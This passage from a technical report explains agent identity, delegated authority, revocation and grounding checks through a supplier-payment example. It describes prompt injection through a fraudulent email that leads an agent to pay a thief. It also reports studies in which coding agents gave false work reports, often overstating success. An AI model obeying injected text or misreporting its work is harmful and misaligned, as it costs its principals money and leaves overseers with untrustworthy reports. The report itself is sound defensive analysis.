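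NIST drew on those comments for its August post, where it argues that companies should build on existing identity standards instead of reverting to shared passwords and permanent keys. It also describes where those standards are hard to apply. Agents that run on an employee's laptop under the employee's account can impersonate that person, and are hard for a company to track in a central register. The standards are even harder to apply to consumers' agents, because a shop has little or no control over how a customer's agent identifies itself. If the customer has given the agent a password, the shop may not even notice that an agent is calling. In October NIST published a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The project is meant to produce a practice guide with worked examples, but for now it covers only agents inside organisations, not external agents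 from untrusted sources.

The more detailed technical work is at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. The IETF's record of the draft shows that WIMSE, its working group on the identity of running programs, had adopted the AIMS proposal by September. Adoption means the group will develop the text, but it has not approved it as a standard. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, by the people behind the proposal, argues that the existing standards are enough, and that engineers keep reinventing tools that already work instead of assembling them.

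That seems right for a company's own agents, since SPIFFE and OAuth already provide most of what the payment example requires. It is less convincing on the basic question of what an identifier refers to. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026), the digital identity consultant Heather Flanagan reports that the OAuth group spent part of the autumn reconsidering its long-standing assumptions. The discussion continued at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November. Flanagan writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups examined the assumptions behind OAuth's identifiers for client software. She observes that engineers have not always been precise about whether they mean a piece of software or one instance of it. That vagueness matters more with agents, because an agent can create sub-agents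 partway through a task.

Another session at IETF 127 considered forming a group called AUDIT to work on tracing what agents do and on whose authority. The agenda set aside half an hour to discuss the group's scope and charter, and listed privacy among the topics.

When agents call services outside their own company, an administrator can't register each one, because a platform may create hundreds of short-lived agents a day. *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), an early draft from 2 November by engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Okta and two other companies, proposes that the administrator register the platform once. The platform then vouches for each of its agents with a signed statement, and the service applies its own policy to decide what that agent may do.

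This would save a lot of work, but the service would depend heavily on the platform. If the platform checks its agents carelessly, or a thief steals its signing key, the service could accept any number of false agents with valid signatures. A service would be wise to limit what a new agent can do, even if its credentials look good.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the sender could use the agent's private key, but not that the sender was the agent. A thief who copies the key can sign requests until the identity token expires. Security hardware that never releases the key makes copying much harder, but a thief who has taken over the agent's program can use the hardware to sign requests without copying the key. Short expiry times may not help in that case either, because the platform will keep renewing the token if it fails to detect the intrusion.

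A signature also can't show whether someone has hijacked the agent through text it read. Attestation checks the program, which hidden text in an email doesn't change. If that text causes the model to request a payment to a thief, the program signs the request like any other. Keeping the key away from the model stops the model from leaking it, but not from requesting a harmful payment through the usual tool call.

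A signed request can also be a mistake. Suppose the purchasing agent loses its record of paying an invoice and pays it again. The second request has a new token identifier, so it passes the reuse check, which catches only copies of earlier requests.

Even in these cases, signatures make an investigation easier. If each of the ten instances signs with its own key, the engineer can find in the log which instance's key was used to approve the bad payment, then suspend that instance and look at what it had been reading.

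### Privacy

Identifying an agent can expose the person who uses it. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. That request reveals much more than a record of visits to airline websites would. She worries most that several services could recognise the same agent and combine what they know about its user, as advertisers already do by tracking people across websites.

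Some services may also want to identify agents for reasons that don't help the user. Flanagan notes that an agent that compares prices and buys the cheapest ticket never looks at an advertisement. A shop that can recognise agents could turn them away, which would be especially hard on people who rely on them because of a disability.

Flanagan points out that a service can often check an agent's authority without learning who its user is. A hotel needs to know that the agent can pay for the room, but it may not need to know who asked the agent to search. Some services, such as a website with a public train timetable, may not need to identify the agent at all.

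Identifiers can also be designed to reveal less. Those in *Workload Authorization Grant* are opaque, so an outsider can't read a name or a job from them. But the draft says the platform never reassigns an identifier, and two services that receive the same one can still use it to link their records. A platform could prevent this by giving an agent a different identifier at each service. It would then have to keep a list connecting the identifiers, which thieves would want to steal and others could obtain with a court order.

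The opposing argument is that someone should be responsible for what an agent does. In comments to NIST, the identity company SpruceID proposed that every working agent have a unique identifier traceable to its organisation and to a responsible legal person. This makes sense when an agent moves money, because a supplier missing 48,000 euros needs someone to hold to account. But the payment service may not need to know the responsible person's name in advance. The company or platform behind the agent could keep the name and disclose it only in a dispute.

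The loss of privacy is small for the three agents in the payment example, because they act for a company and the supplier already knows which one. The loss can be large when an agent acts for an individual. A service could reasonably require strong identification for payments and other consequential actions, and let agents read public pages without identification.

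## How is authority passed from a person to an agent and its sub-agents?

A signed request can prove to a payment service that the purchasing agent sent it. But the agent is spending the company's money, so the service must also check whether someone entitled to spend that money asked for the payment. Delegation means passing some of one party's authority to another. The finance director might delegate to the purchasing agent, which might then delegate part of the work to a sub-agent.

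### Impersonation and delegation

The simplest method is to let the agent use the director's own login. *RFC 8693*, the OAuth standard for trading one token for another, calls this kind of arrangement impersonation. The payment service can't distinguish the agent from the director. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and its token identifies both the director and the agent.

Suppose the company requires the director to approve any agent-drafted payment above 10,000 euros. An agent with the director's login can draft the payment and then approve it, and the company can't cut off that agent without changing the director's password. With delegation, the agent has its own token, so the payment service can refuse approvals from the agent, and the company can cancel the token while the director keeps working.

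### A token exchange for a supplier payment

At 14:00 the director asks the purchasing agent to pay this week's suppliers, up to 20,000 euros in total. Under RFC 8693, the exchange could go like this:

1. The director signs in, and the agent's program receives a token that represents the director. A field called "may_act" lists the purchasing agent as a program that may act for the director.
2. The program sends this token to the company's authorization server, together with a token that identifies the agent. It asks for permission to use the payment service.
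3. The server checks both tokens against the company's policy. It can refuse, or grant less than the program asked for.
4. If the server agrees, it issues a new token. The subject field ("sub") contains the director and the actor field ("act") contains the purchasing agent. Other fields limit the token to the payment service, to supplier payments and to one hour.
5. The agent presents the new token with each payment. The payment service checks that the director may spend the money and that the agent may act for the director.

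The server should also authenticate the program requesting the exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that otherwise anyone holding a stolen token could exchange it for others.

The 20,000 euro limit takes extra work because OAuth permissions are usually short labels, such as "pay-suppliers", and each service defines its own. The company has to express the amount in a form that the payment service understands.

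If the purchasing agent creates a sub-agent to handle freight invoices, the freight agent can go through the same exchange. Its token still has the director as the subject, but the actor field now has the freight agent as the current actor, with the purchasing agent nested inside as an earlier one. An investigator can read the whole chain from the token, but the payment service must ignore the earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a payment, because they are "informational only" under the standard.

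*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that recording a chain of delegation does not narrow the authority passed along it. The standard allows the new token to carry less authority than the one the program traded in, but doesn't require it. The new token can even last longer, and in one of the standard's examples it expires 59 minutes after the old one.

### Attenuation

Attenuation is the rule that delegated authority can shrink but never grow. In symbols:

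Scope(c) ⊆ Grant(c) ∩ Scope(p)

Here c is the sub-agent (the child) and p is the agent that created it (the parent). An agent's scope is everything it may do, and Grant(c) is the authority somebody has assigned to the sub-agent. The symbol ∩ means the overlap of two sets, and ⊆ means "no more than". The sub-agent can therefore do only what both its own grant and its parent's scope allow.

At 14:40 the purchasing agent creates the freight agent with a 5,000 euro limit and a one-hour expiry. By mistake, it also includes permission to edit the supplier register, which it doesn't have itself.

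| | Purchasing agent's scope | Grant to the freight agent | Freight agent's scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Read invoices, pay suppliers | Pay suppliers, edit the supplier register | Pay suppliers |
| Limit | 20,000 euros | 5,000 euros | 5,000 euros |
| Expiry | 15:00 | 15:40 | 15:00 |

The freight agent gets 20 minutes instead of an hour, and it can't touch the register. If the purchasing agent had offered it a limit of 30,000 euros, the overlap would have been 20,000. The fraudulent request for 48,000 euros exceeds both agents' limits, so neither could pay it even if the email convinced them.

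Prohibitions accumulate along the chain. If the director rules out foreign accounts and the purchasing agent rules out advance payments, the freight agent must obey both.

The rule doesn't stop sub-agents from jointly overspending a shared budget. The purchasing agent could create five sub-agents with 5,000 euros each, all within its own limit, and together they could spend 25,000. Muruaga proposes that each agent inherit the amount already used further up the chain. Muruaga applies this to budgets such as computing cost and irreversible actions, but the arithmetic is the same for euros. If the purchasing agent has already spent 17,000, the freight agent can spend only 3,000, even if its nominal limit is higher.

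Sub-agents that work at the same time also need a shared counter, or two of them could both find 5,000 euros left and both spend it. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) deals with this by reserving the amount against the overall limit before it issues a single-use credential.

Software outside the agents has to enforce all of this. In Muruaga's design, a gateway works out the narrower scope at each step. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), the parent instead signs the sub-agent's token, and the service that receives it checks that the scope at each step is no broader than at the one before. The tokens in *SentinelAgent* (2026) also contain a fingerprint of the parent's token, which makes it hard to move a token from one chain to another.

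Muruaga tested the gateway on 99 chains with between two and eight steps. It gave the expected answer every time, allowing 23 and blocking 76. Since Muruaga also wrote the tests, they mostly show that the software follows its own rules. In a separate test on simulated banking tasks, an agent completed 68.8% of the tasks without the controls and 58.8% with them, even though a simulated person could approve actions that the system had held. With the controls but without that person, it completed 50.0%. The controls included more than attenuation, so narrow scopes may account for only part of the drop.

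Attenuation also doesn't ensure that a sub-agent receives only the authority it needs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a model may be choosing the scope. A purchasing agent follows the rule even if it passes on its full 20,000 euro limit to have a 300 euro invoice paid.

### The confused deputy

An agent that stays within its scope can still be a confused deputy, tricked into using its authority for the wrong person. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, which turns source code into a working program, and name a file for debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to the company's billing file, because it recorded how much computing time each user consumed. When a user named the billing file for the debugging output,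 the compiler overwrote it.

Authentication could not have prevented this, because the compiler's identity was genuine. A University of Texas lecture, *Confused Deputy*, explains that the operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to the billing file, and it was. The compiler had authority from both the user and the administrator, and the check did not show which it was using.

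The purchasing agent is in the same position when it reads a supplier's email. The sender has no authority over the company's money but can supply an account number, and the agent has the authority to send money to that account. If a thief's email asks for 4,800 euros and the agent pays, the agent's signature is valid, the director's delegation is genuine and the amount is within the limit.

The lecture's remedy is a capability, a credential that combines a permission with the particular thing it applies to. A program that receives a capability for one file can't use it to write to another. For payments, the accounts department could issue a token that allows the agent to pay one invoice into the account listed in the supplier register. The agent could not use that token to pay a new account, even if it received an email with instructions to do so. This protection depends on the person or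 program that creates the token, because a clerk who copied the account number from the fraudulent email would create a token that authorised the fraudulent payment.

Muruaga's results suggest that an agent can do a lot of harm without exceeding its legitimate authority. One test used InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 simulated attacks, and assumed that the agent always obeyed the attacker. A rule against risky combinations of actions, such as reading private data and then sending it out, stopped all 544 attempts to steal data. But 60% of the 510 attempts to cause direct harm got through, because each needed only one action that the agent had permission to take.

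### A delegation that strangers can verify

A token exchange is fairly easy inside one company, where every service trusts the same authorization server. An outside service needs other evidence. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed that an agent carry three tokens:

- a user ID token, like those that websites already use for logins, which identifies the person
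- an agent ID token, which identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits
- a delegation token, which the user signs and which sets out what the agent may do

The delegation token contains references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes, so a thief can't attach it to a different agent. It should also have an expiry time or an address where services can check whether the user has cancelled it.

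South and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an agent that logs in to a medical portal as a doctor. The portal treats it as the doctor and gives it the full patient record, including a video that it can't process. The agent makes a diagnosis from the text alone, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning that it didn't use all the information. With information about the agent's limits, the portal could have requested that a person review the video.

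The proposal also lets people set limits in plain language. The director might write, "Pay this week's freight bills, but nothing to a new account." A language model would translate this into a formal rule, the director would review it, and ordinary software would enforce it. South and colleagues prefer rules about resources, such as accounts and files, because these are easier to list than every task an agent might attempt. They acknowledge that the model could mistranslate the instruction, that a prompt injection could make it write a broader rule, and that the user might miss the error. They left testing these translations to later work.

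Clear delegation may also help in court. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a company can be responsible for an act that a reasonable outsider believed its representative was allowed to perform. South and colleagues cite the case of Air Canada, which lost after arguing that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. It's uncertain how courts will apply this doctrine to more independent agents, but a signed record of the agent's limits would reduce disputes about what it was authorized to do.

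### Signed mandates for payments

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, applies a similar idea to shopping. A mandate is a signed record of what the user has authorised. The checkout mandate, which goes to the merchant, covers what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies, covers how it may pay. One of the cases in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is a user who wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. If the user will be away at that moment, the purchase works like this:

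1. The user reviews the conditions on a screen that ordinary software controls, not a language model, and signs them. This creates "open" mandates, which include the agent's public key so that other programs can't use them.
2. The agent finds tickets, and the merchant signs the final order.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that specific order.
4. The merchant and the payment companies check, again with ordinary software, that the order meets the user's conditions.

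A user who is present signs the closed mandates directly. Older descriptions, such as one from PayPal, use the names "cart mandate" and "intent mandate".

According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, an agent must not present further open mandates until it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. Otherwise it could use the same $1,000 authorisation at two ticket sites. But this rule works only if the agent follows it, and the agent is the part an attacker is most likely to hijack. *Provable Authority* cites work by Lan and colleagues that adds a check to AP2 so that an authorisation works only once, even if several requests arrive together. That seems much safer than relying on the agent.

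AP2 is moving to the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry standards group. In April, the alliance announced plans for payment specifications based on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. The card industry's technical body, EMVCo, has released its own draft framework for comment. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would let the parties to a card payment find out what the consumer authorised the agent to do.

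AP2's specification leaves out the transfer of a mandate from one shopping agent to another. This is a large gap for the company with the three agents, because AP2 covers the step from the director to the purchasing agent but not the step to the freight agent.

### Chains that cross organisations

Suppose the purchasing agent asks a shipping company's agent to arrange a delivery, and that agent asks a customs broker's agent to pay the import duty. The chain now has three agents in three organisations, and the broker's agent is about to spend money for a director it has never dealt with.

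The director's instructions may be lost as they pass from agent to agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how each agent may pass on only a summary of the task, and the last one may then call a service with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The service can authenticate the call but can't connect it to anything the director approved.

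A complete record of the delegation chain would help, but there is no consistent way to write one. In an early draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing standards don't define a common way to represent delegated actors across token types. SpruceID, which sells an alternative, likewise argues in *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) that OAuth and related standards don't fully cover delegation chains.

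Even with a common format, the organisations would have to agree on what the permissions mean. A program can easily check that 5,000 euros is less than 20,000, but it is much harder to tell whether "clear goods through customs" includes paying duty, or whether it is narrower than "arrange delivery". *Overlaying Governance* (2026) leaves each field of application to decide, in general, which scopes are narrower than others.

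South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent translate the limits into the terms of its own system and send the translation back to the user or the first agent for approval. This would catch some misunderstandings before any money moves. The broker would still have to enforce the limits on its own agent, and the director would have to trust the broker to do so.

Many organisations rely on manually managed access lists and unsigned credentials. The OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026) warns that these break down across organisations and push systems towards allowing everything. Researchers broadly agree that a delegation chain should stay on record, narrow authority at each step, tie it to a task and leave evidence for auditors. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cautions that this agreement rests on a few early sources. It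 identifies the main open problem as describing a task precisely enough for software to check and clearly enough for users to understand.

### Expiry and revocation along a chain

In *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (World Economic Forum, 2026), Andrew Shikiar, chief executive of the FIDO Alliance, argues that people must be able to withdraw an agent's authority at any time. Token expiry alone can't provide this. If the director discovers a fraud at 14:45 and cancels the purchasing agent's token, the freight agent's token still works until 15:00. RFC 8693 does not link the two tokens after the exchange, so cancelling one doesn't affect the other unless the company links them itself.

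Shorter expiry times reduce the exposure. With five-minute tokens, the freight agent could continue for at most five minutes after the authorization server stopped renewing them. But the server would have to issue each agent 12 tokens an hour, and a brief outage would stop every agent.

A service can instead check for revocation with every request. Under *AGENTCAP*, the service checks each token for revocation, from the last back to the original, and never relies on an earlier result. Once the service could learn that the director had cancelled the purchasing agent's authority, the freight agent's next payment would fail. In the customs example, though, the service would need up-to-date information from three organisations, and a rule for what to do when one of them doesn't respond.

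SpruceID recommends status lists, which let a service check whether a credential is still valid without revealing to the issuer which credential it is checking. This protects the user's privacy, but a copy of the list the service downloaded at 14:30 won't include a cancellation made at 14:45.

A shared agent can receive authority from several people. If the director and a warehouse manager both use the contract agent, cancelling the director's delegation shouldn't cut off the manager. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that removes one delegation and preserves access as long as another independent route remains valid. This works well when a director leaves the company, but if an attacker has taken over the contract agent itself, the company needs to cancel every route.

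The company may learn that the intake agent has been reading malicious emails while the purchasing agent's token is still valid. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) proposes that a security alert at either end of a delegation should affect the whole task, so that the system can restrict the other agents immediately. The company could then hold the freight agent's payments while it investigates, though this would delay legitimate payments if the alert is false. Revoking a token cannot recall payments that the bank has already accepted, and stopping work already in progress requires separate measures.

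## How does software check that a source supports a claim?

A valid delegation can show that the purchasing agent may pay suppliers, but not that the company owes this supplier 48,000 euros or that the contract mentions a new bank account. A grounding check tests whether the cited documents support claims like these. The software typically splits the agent's output into claims, finds the passages relevant to each one, scores how well those passages support it, and combines the scores into a verdict.

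### What counts as support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a definition that later studies of citations adopted. A statement is "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary reader would agree with it when "According to the source" is added to the front. For example, "According to the contract, the price is 40 euros" passes if the contract gives that price and fails if the contract doesn't mention a price.

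The reader has to judge what the statement means in context. In one example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers, "he was 25 years old". The source gives only his date of birth and the album's release date, but it supports the answer because the reader can work out his age from them. A statement fails if the reader can't tell what it means or if any part of it is unsupported.

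Support is different from truth. A forged contract can support a false claim, and a true claim is unsupported if the cited documents don't contain it. Support is also different from relevance. *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the documentation for AWS's service, gives an example in which a user asks for the capital of Japan and receives the answer "The capital of UK is London". The source supports this answer, but the answer is irrelevant to the question.

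A citation alone doesn't show that the source supports the sentence either. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check answers from four AI search engines, and the citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. That figure comes from systems that are now long out of date.

### Splitting the output into claims

Suppose the contract agent writes, "The contract sets a price of 40 euros and allows a change of bank account by email." This sentence contains two claims, and the contract may support only the first. A language model usually splits such sentences into separate claims.

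*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) sets three requirements for extracted claims. They must follow from the original text, cover everything verifiable in it, and keep the context that affects the verdict. For example, if the agent writes that the price was 40 euros under the 2023 contract, the software shouldn't shorten this to "the price was 40 euros", because the check might then compare it with a newer contract and reject a correct statement.

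The tool Claimify first removes text that nobody could verify, such as opinions. It then drops any ambiguous sentence whose meaning the context doesn't settle. This is sensible for fact-checking an article, but it could be dangerous for an agent if the program treats a dropped sentence as one that passed. An ambiguous sentence about a bank account, for example, should count as unsupported.

It's unclear how finely to split a sentence into claims. *VeriFact* (2025) defines an atomic claim as a single assertion that can't be divided further, but Metropolitansky and Larson point out that there is no natural place to stop dividing. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, and arguably also the claim that California exists. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small model trained to check claims against sources, found that splitting sentences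 further didn't consistently improve accuracy and took two to four times as much computation. Splitting does still show which half of the contract sentence failed.

### Scoring a claim against its source

Most methods rely on entailment. A passage entails a claim if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. An entailment model takes both as input and gives a probability for each of three possibilities: the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. A contract that requires a signed letter to change bank details contradicts the claim about email, while one that doesn't mention bank details neither entails nor contradicts it. The claim lacks support in both cases, but in the second the agent may just have cited the wrong document.

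The relevant sentence can be hard to find in a long contract. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, compare each claim with the whole document, then with its halves, quarters, eighths and sixteenths, which makes up to 31 comparisons. They calculate:

score = highest entailment probability − highest contradiction probability

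The two probabilities can come from different passages. If one clause supports the claim about email with probability 0.10 and another contradicts it with probability 0.85, the score is −0.75. If no clause in the contract is relevant to the claim, both probabilities are low and the score is close to zero.

Some claims can only be verified by combining documents. If the delivery note records 1,200 units and the contract sets a price of 40 euros per unit, the company owes 48,000 euros. *MiniCheck* normally checks each document separately and accepts a claim if any one of them supports it, so it could reject the 48,000-euro figure unless the company joins the two documents before the check.

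### Combining the scores

Suppose the price claim in the contract agent's sentence scores 0.97, the change-of-account claim scores 0.08, and the company blocks any output that scores below 0.5. Whether the sentence is blocked depends on how the software combines the two scores. The last column of the table covers a longer report with nine claims at 0.97 and one at 0.08.

| Method | Two claims | Ten claims |
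|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.525, passes | 0.881, passes |
| Geometric mean (multiply the n scores and take the nth root) | 0.279, blocked | 0.756, passes |
| Minimum | 0.08, blocked | 0.08, blocked |

*HalluScan* (2026) averages the scores, *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) takes the minimum, and Oukelmoun and colleagues use the geometric mean. Oukelmoun and colleagues also reject the whole output if any claim scores zero or less, but this rule could miss a claim that the contract doesn't address, because the claim might score just above zero.

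The average is a reasonable measure of how much of a text its sources support, but a poor basis for a payment, because nine correct statements about the contract don't make a wrong account number less harmful. Oukelmoun and colleagues found a similar problem with news summaries. Checking each summary as a whole caught 52% of the unfaithful ones, while their method caught at least 96% but raised more false alarms. Their method changed both how the text was split and how the source was divided, so the contribution of each change is unknown.

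Using the minimum can also block correct reports. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, it will block about 45% of entirely correct reports with 30 claims. A company can reduce these false rejections by applying the minimum only to claims that the action depends on. For a payment, those might be the amount, the supplier and the account.

After the check, the software can block the output, repair it, or pass it on with a warning. This choice matters more when the output will trigger an action.

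### Small checkers and large judges

An entailment model can be fairly small. The one Oukelmoun and colleagues use has 435 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and needs less than a gigabyte of graphics memory. It processes the claim and the passage once and returns probabilities without generating text.

*MiniCheck* has 770 million parameters and was trained on artificial examples. Its developers had GPT-4 write documents in which a fact followed only from two sentences taken together. Removing one of those sentences usually left the fact unsupported, which gave the developers two nearly identical documents, one that supported the fact and one that didn't. On about 13,000 claims, *MiniCheck* came close to GPT-4's accuracy and cost $0.24 to run, compared with $107 for GPT-4.

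The alternative is to give a large general-purpose model the source and the claim and ask for a verdict. Such a judge needs no special training and, unlike *MiniCheck*, can explain its answer. The price gap is still large with current models. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a commercial checker that returns a verdict and a probability but no text. On 495 claims, balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported claims) was 73.8% for Astra and 73.3% for Jev. Checking a thousand claims cost $8.93 with Astra and about 5 cents with Jev.

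However, Jev, the cheaper checker, accepted 23% of the unsupported claims, while Astra accepted 14%. Do Rosario and Atef, who work for a company that sells document-based AI assistants, also tried sending only Jev's less confident verdicts to Astra. This cut the cost to $2.92 with about the same accuracy as Astra alone, but sending the same share of claims at random worked just as well. Jev's probabilities also need careful interpretation, because when Jev put the chance of support at about 5%, people had marked 29% of the claims as supported.

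A larger model isn't always better at judging claims. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model judged 186 of 300 claims correctly, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family got 156 right. The larger model was much more likely to answer that there wasn't enough information.

Cost and speed matter because one output can require many checks. According to *MiniCheck*, a biography of 110 to 150 words can contain 26 to 41 claims, and checking each against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons. At the prices above, 200 comparisons would cost about 1 cent with Jev and $1.79 with Astra. *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (2026) notes that most large judges take several seconds, which is too slow for many live checks.

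Ordinary code is much faster than a language model at checking claims against a table or database. The rule-based checker in *VERITYGATE* (2026) typically verified 14 claims in about 9 microseconds. A company doesn't need a language model to check whether an account number matches the supplier register.

### Citation precision and recall

Two measures describe how well a text uses its citations. In the version by Liu and colleagues:

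citation recall = fully supported statements / statements that need support

citation precision = (F + P) / all citations

F is the number of citations that fully support their statement on their own. P is the number of citations that support only part of their statement, included only when the statement's citations together support all of it and no single citation does.

Suppose the contract agent writes four statements:

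- The price is 40 euros per unit (cites the contract).
- The supplier delivered 1,200 units (cites the delivery note and the contract).
- The company owes 48,000 euros for 1,200 units at 40 euros each (cites both).
- The supplier can change its account by email (cites the contract).

The first three statements have full support, so recall is 3/4, or 75%. Of the six citations, the contract for the price and the delivery note for the quantity fully support their statements. Both citations for the 48,000 euros count as partial support. The other two citations are to the contract, which adds nothing to the second statement and doesn't support the fourth. Precision is therefore (2 + 2)/6, or 67%.

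People did the judging in that study. Gao, Yen and colleagues automated both measures with an entailment model in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). For recall, the model reads all of a statement's citations together. For precision, it treats a citation as irrelevant if that citation can't support the statement alone and the others still can. This method gives the same results here.

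### The services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft

All three companies offer a grounding check that other programs can call, so a company can share one among all its agents.

| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Source, user's question, response | Text to check and up to 200 reference passages | Text, sources, subject area and type of task |
| Result | One score for grounding and one for relevance | Overall support score, citations and optional scores for each claim | Verdict of grounded or ungrounded, with explanations in a slower mode |
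| Setting | Minimum score from 0 to 0.99 | Citation threshold, 0.6 by default | Fast mode or reasoning mode |

AWS suggests starting with a threshold of 0.7 for conversations and answers that involve reasoning, but only in its newer Standard version. The default Classic version lowers the grounding score even for reasonable inferences, so it might flag the 48,000 euros. The same response can score differently in the two versions, so a company that switches should test its thresholds again.

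Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* counts each sentence as one claim and says a check takes less than half a second. The contract agent's sentence would get no citation, because the contract supports only half of it. The overall score roughly measures the share of supported claims, so it would probably be about 0.5 if the agent wrote the two halves as separate sentences. In Google's example, a correct sentence about the film *Titanic* and one that wrongly adds Brad Pitt to the cast score 0.54 together. Using the scores for individual claims is safer.

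Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a preview feature that corrects unsupported text. For example, if a patient's name is Kevin in the text but Jane in the source, the service changes it to Jane. This is convenient for summaries, but it is risky for payments because if a company submitted the fraudulent email as the source, the feature could replace the supplier's correct account number with the thief's.

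In AWS's service, the other checks, including the one for prompt injection, skip any text that a company has marked only as a source. If a company submits a supplier's email as a source, those checks will scan it for hidden instructions only if the company also marks it as content to guard.

### Checking the values in a tool call

These services mainly check text written for people to read. An agent can cause harm before it writes any such text, because the values it passes to a tool, called arguments, determine what the tool does. In an example from *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), a user asks for a flight from London to Paris, but the agent searches for flights to Berlin. It receives a flight number and a price and presents them as a flight to Paris. A check of the final answer alone could miss the error, because the answer matches the user's request and the number and price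 match the tool's result.

*CAST* (2026) checks each argument separately and rejects any that it can't trace to a user's message or a tool's output. Under the definition in *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a correct value is still ungrounded if the user never supplied it, explicitly or implicitly.

For the supplier payment, the check might look like this:

| Argument | Origin of the value | Result |
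|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | Copied from the invoice | Passes |
| Amount: 48,000 euros | 1,200 units on the delivery note times 40 euros in the contract | Passes if the software repeats the calculation |
| Payment date: today | Chosen by the model | Fails unless a company rule supplies the date |
| New bank account | Copied from the email | Fails if only the supplier register counts |

A rule that accepts any tool output would accept the new account number, because the agent read the email through a tool. The company therefore has to choose the acceptable sources for each argument separately.

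### Checking an agent's report of its own work

Agents also make claims about what they have done, such as "I paid the invoice and confirmed that the supplier received the money". The right source for these claims is the log of tool calls, provided the agent can't edit it.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports by coding agents with records of their work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In a separate set of 339 such claims, which agents had admitted to after users challenged them, 69% overstated success. One agent said it had repaired a database's setup, but its code had discarded every instruction. The agent had changed the code, so a check that only confirmed the edit would have passed.

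Simple rules can settle some claims. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) matched any claim that named a file or command to a log entry with the same name. A claim such as "I did not modify the config" counted as supported only if no log entry touched that file. A language model judged the claims that the rules couldn't settle, but it accepted too many. In a sample of 99 claims, it accepted 66, while people who read the same logs accepted 36.

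Rules and models can also apply different standards of support. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a rule-based check with a large model judge on 1,917 agent runs. The rules accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge accepted 6.4%. They agreed on 77.6% of the runs, mostly by both rejecting the answer. These figures imply that both accepted about 2.5% of the answers, so the rules rejected more than half of the answers the judge accepted.

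Even a report with no false claims can leave out something important. *ToolHACE* (2026) treats omitted tool results as a separate kind of error, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that coding agents' reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. A report doesn't have to list every file the agent opened, but it should tell the finance director about a second payment. To catch such omissions, software can check whether the report mentions each consequential action in the log.

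Like an action gate's log, a tool's log may not show the outcome. *AgentSWE* (2026) warns that even a "completed" entry doesn't prove that the work reached the intended state. To check whether the supplier received the money, the software needs a later record from the bank.

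## How often are grounding checks wrong, and what can they not see?

A grounding check can accept a claim that the source doesn't support, or flag one that it does. In recent tests, checkers built on large models caught between half and 86% of unsupported answers, and roughly half of their flags were wrong. Checkers also miss some errors that these scores don't measure, such as when the agent leaves out a contract clause.

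### When most claims are correct

Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported. The checker catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Supported claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags are right, or 30%, and the checker misses 10 unsupported claims. Its verdict is correct for 89.5% of the claims, but a program that never flagged anything would be correct for 95%.

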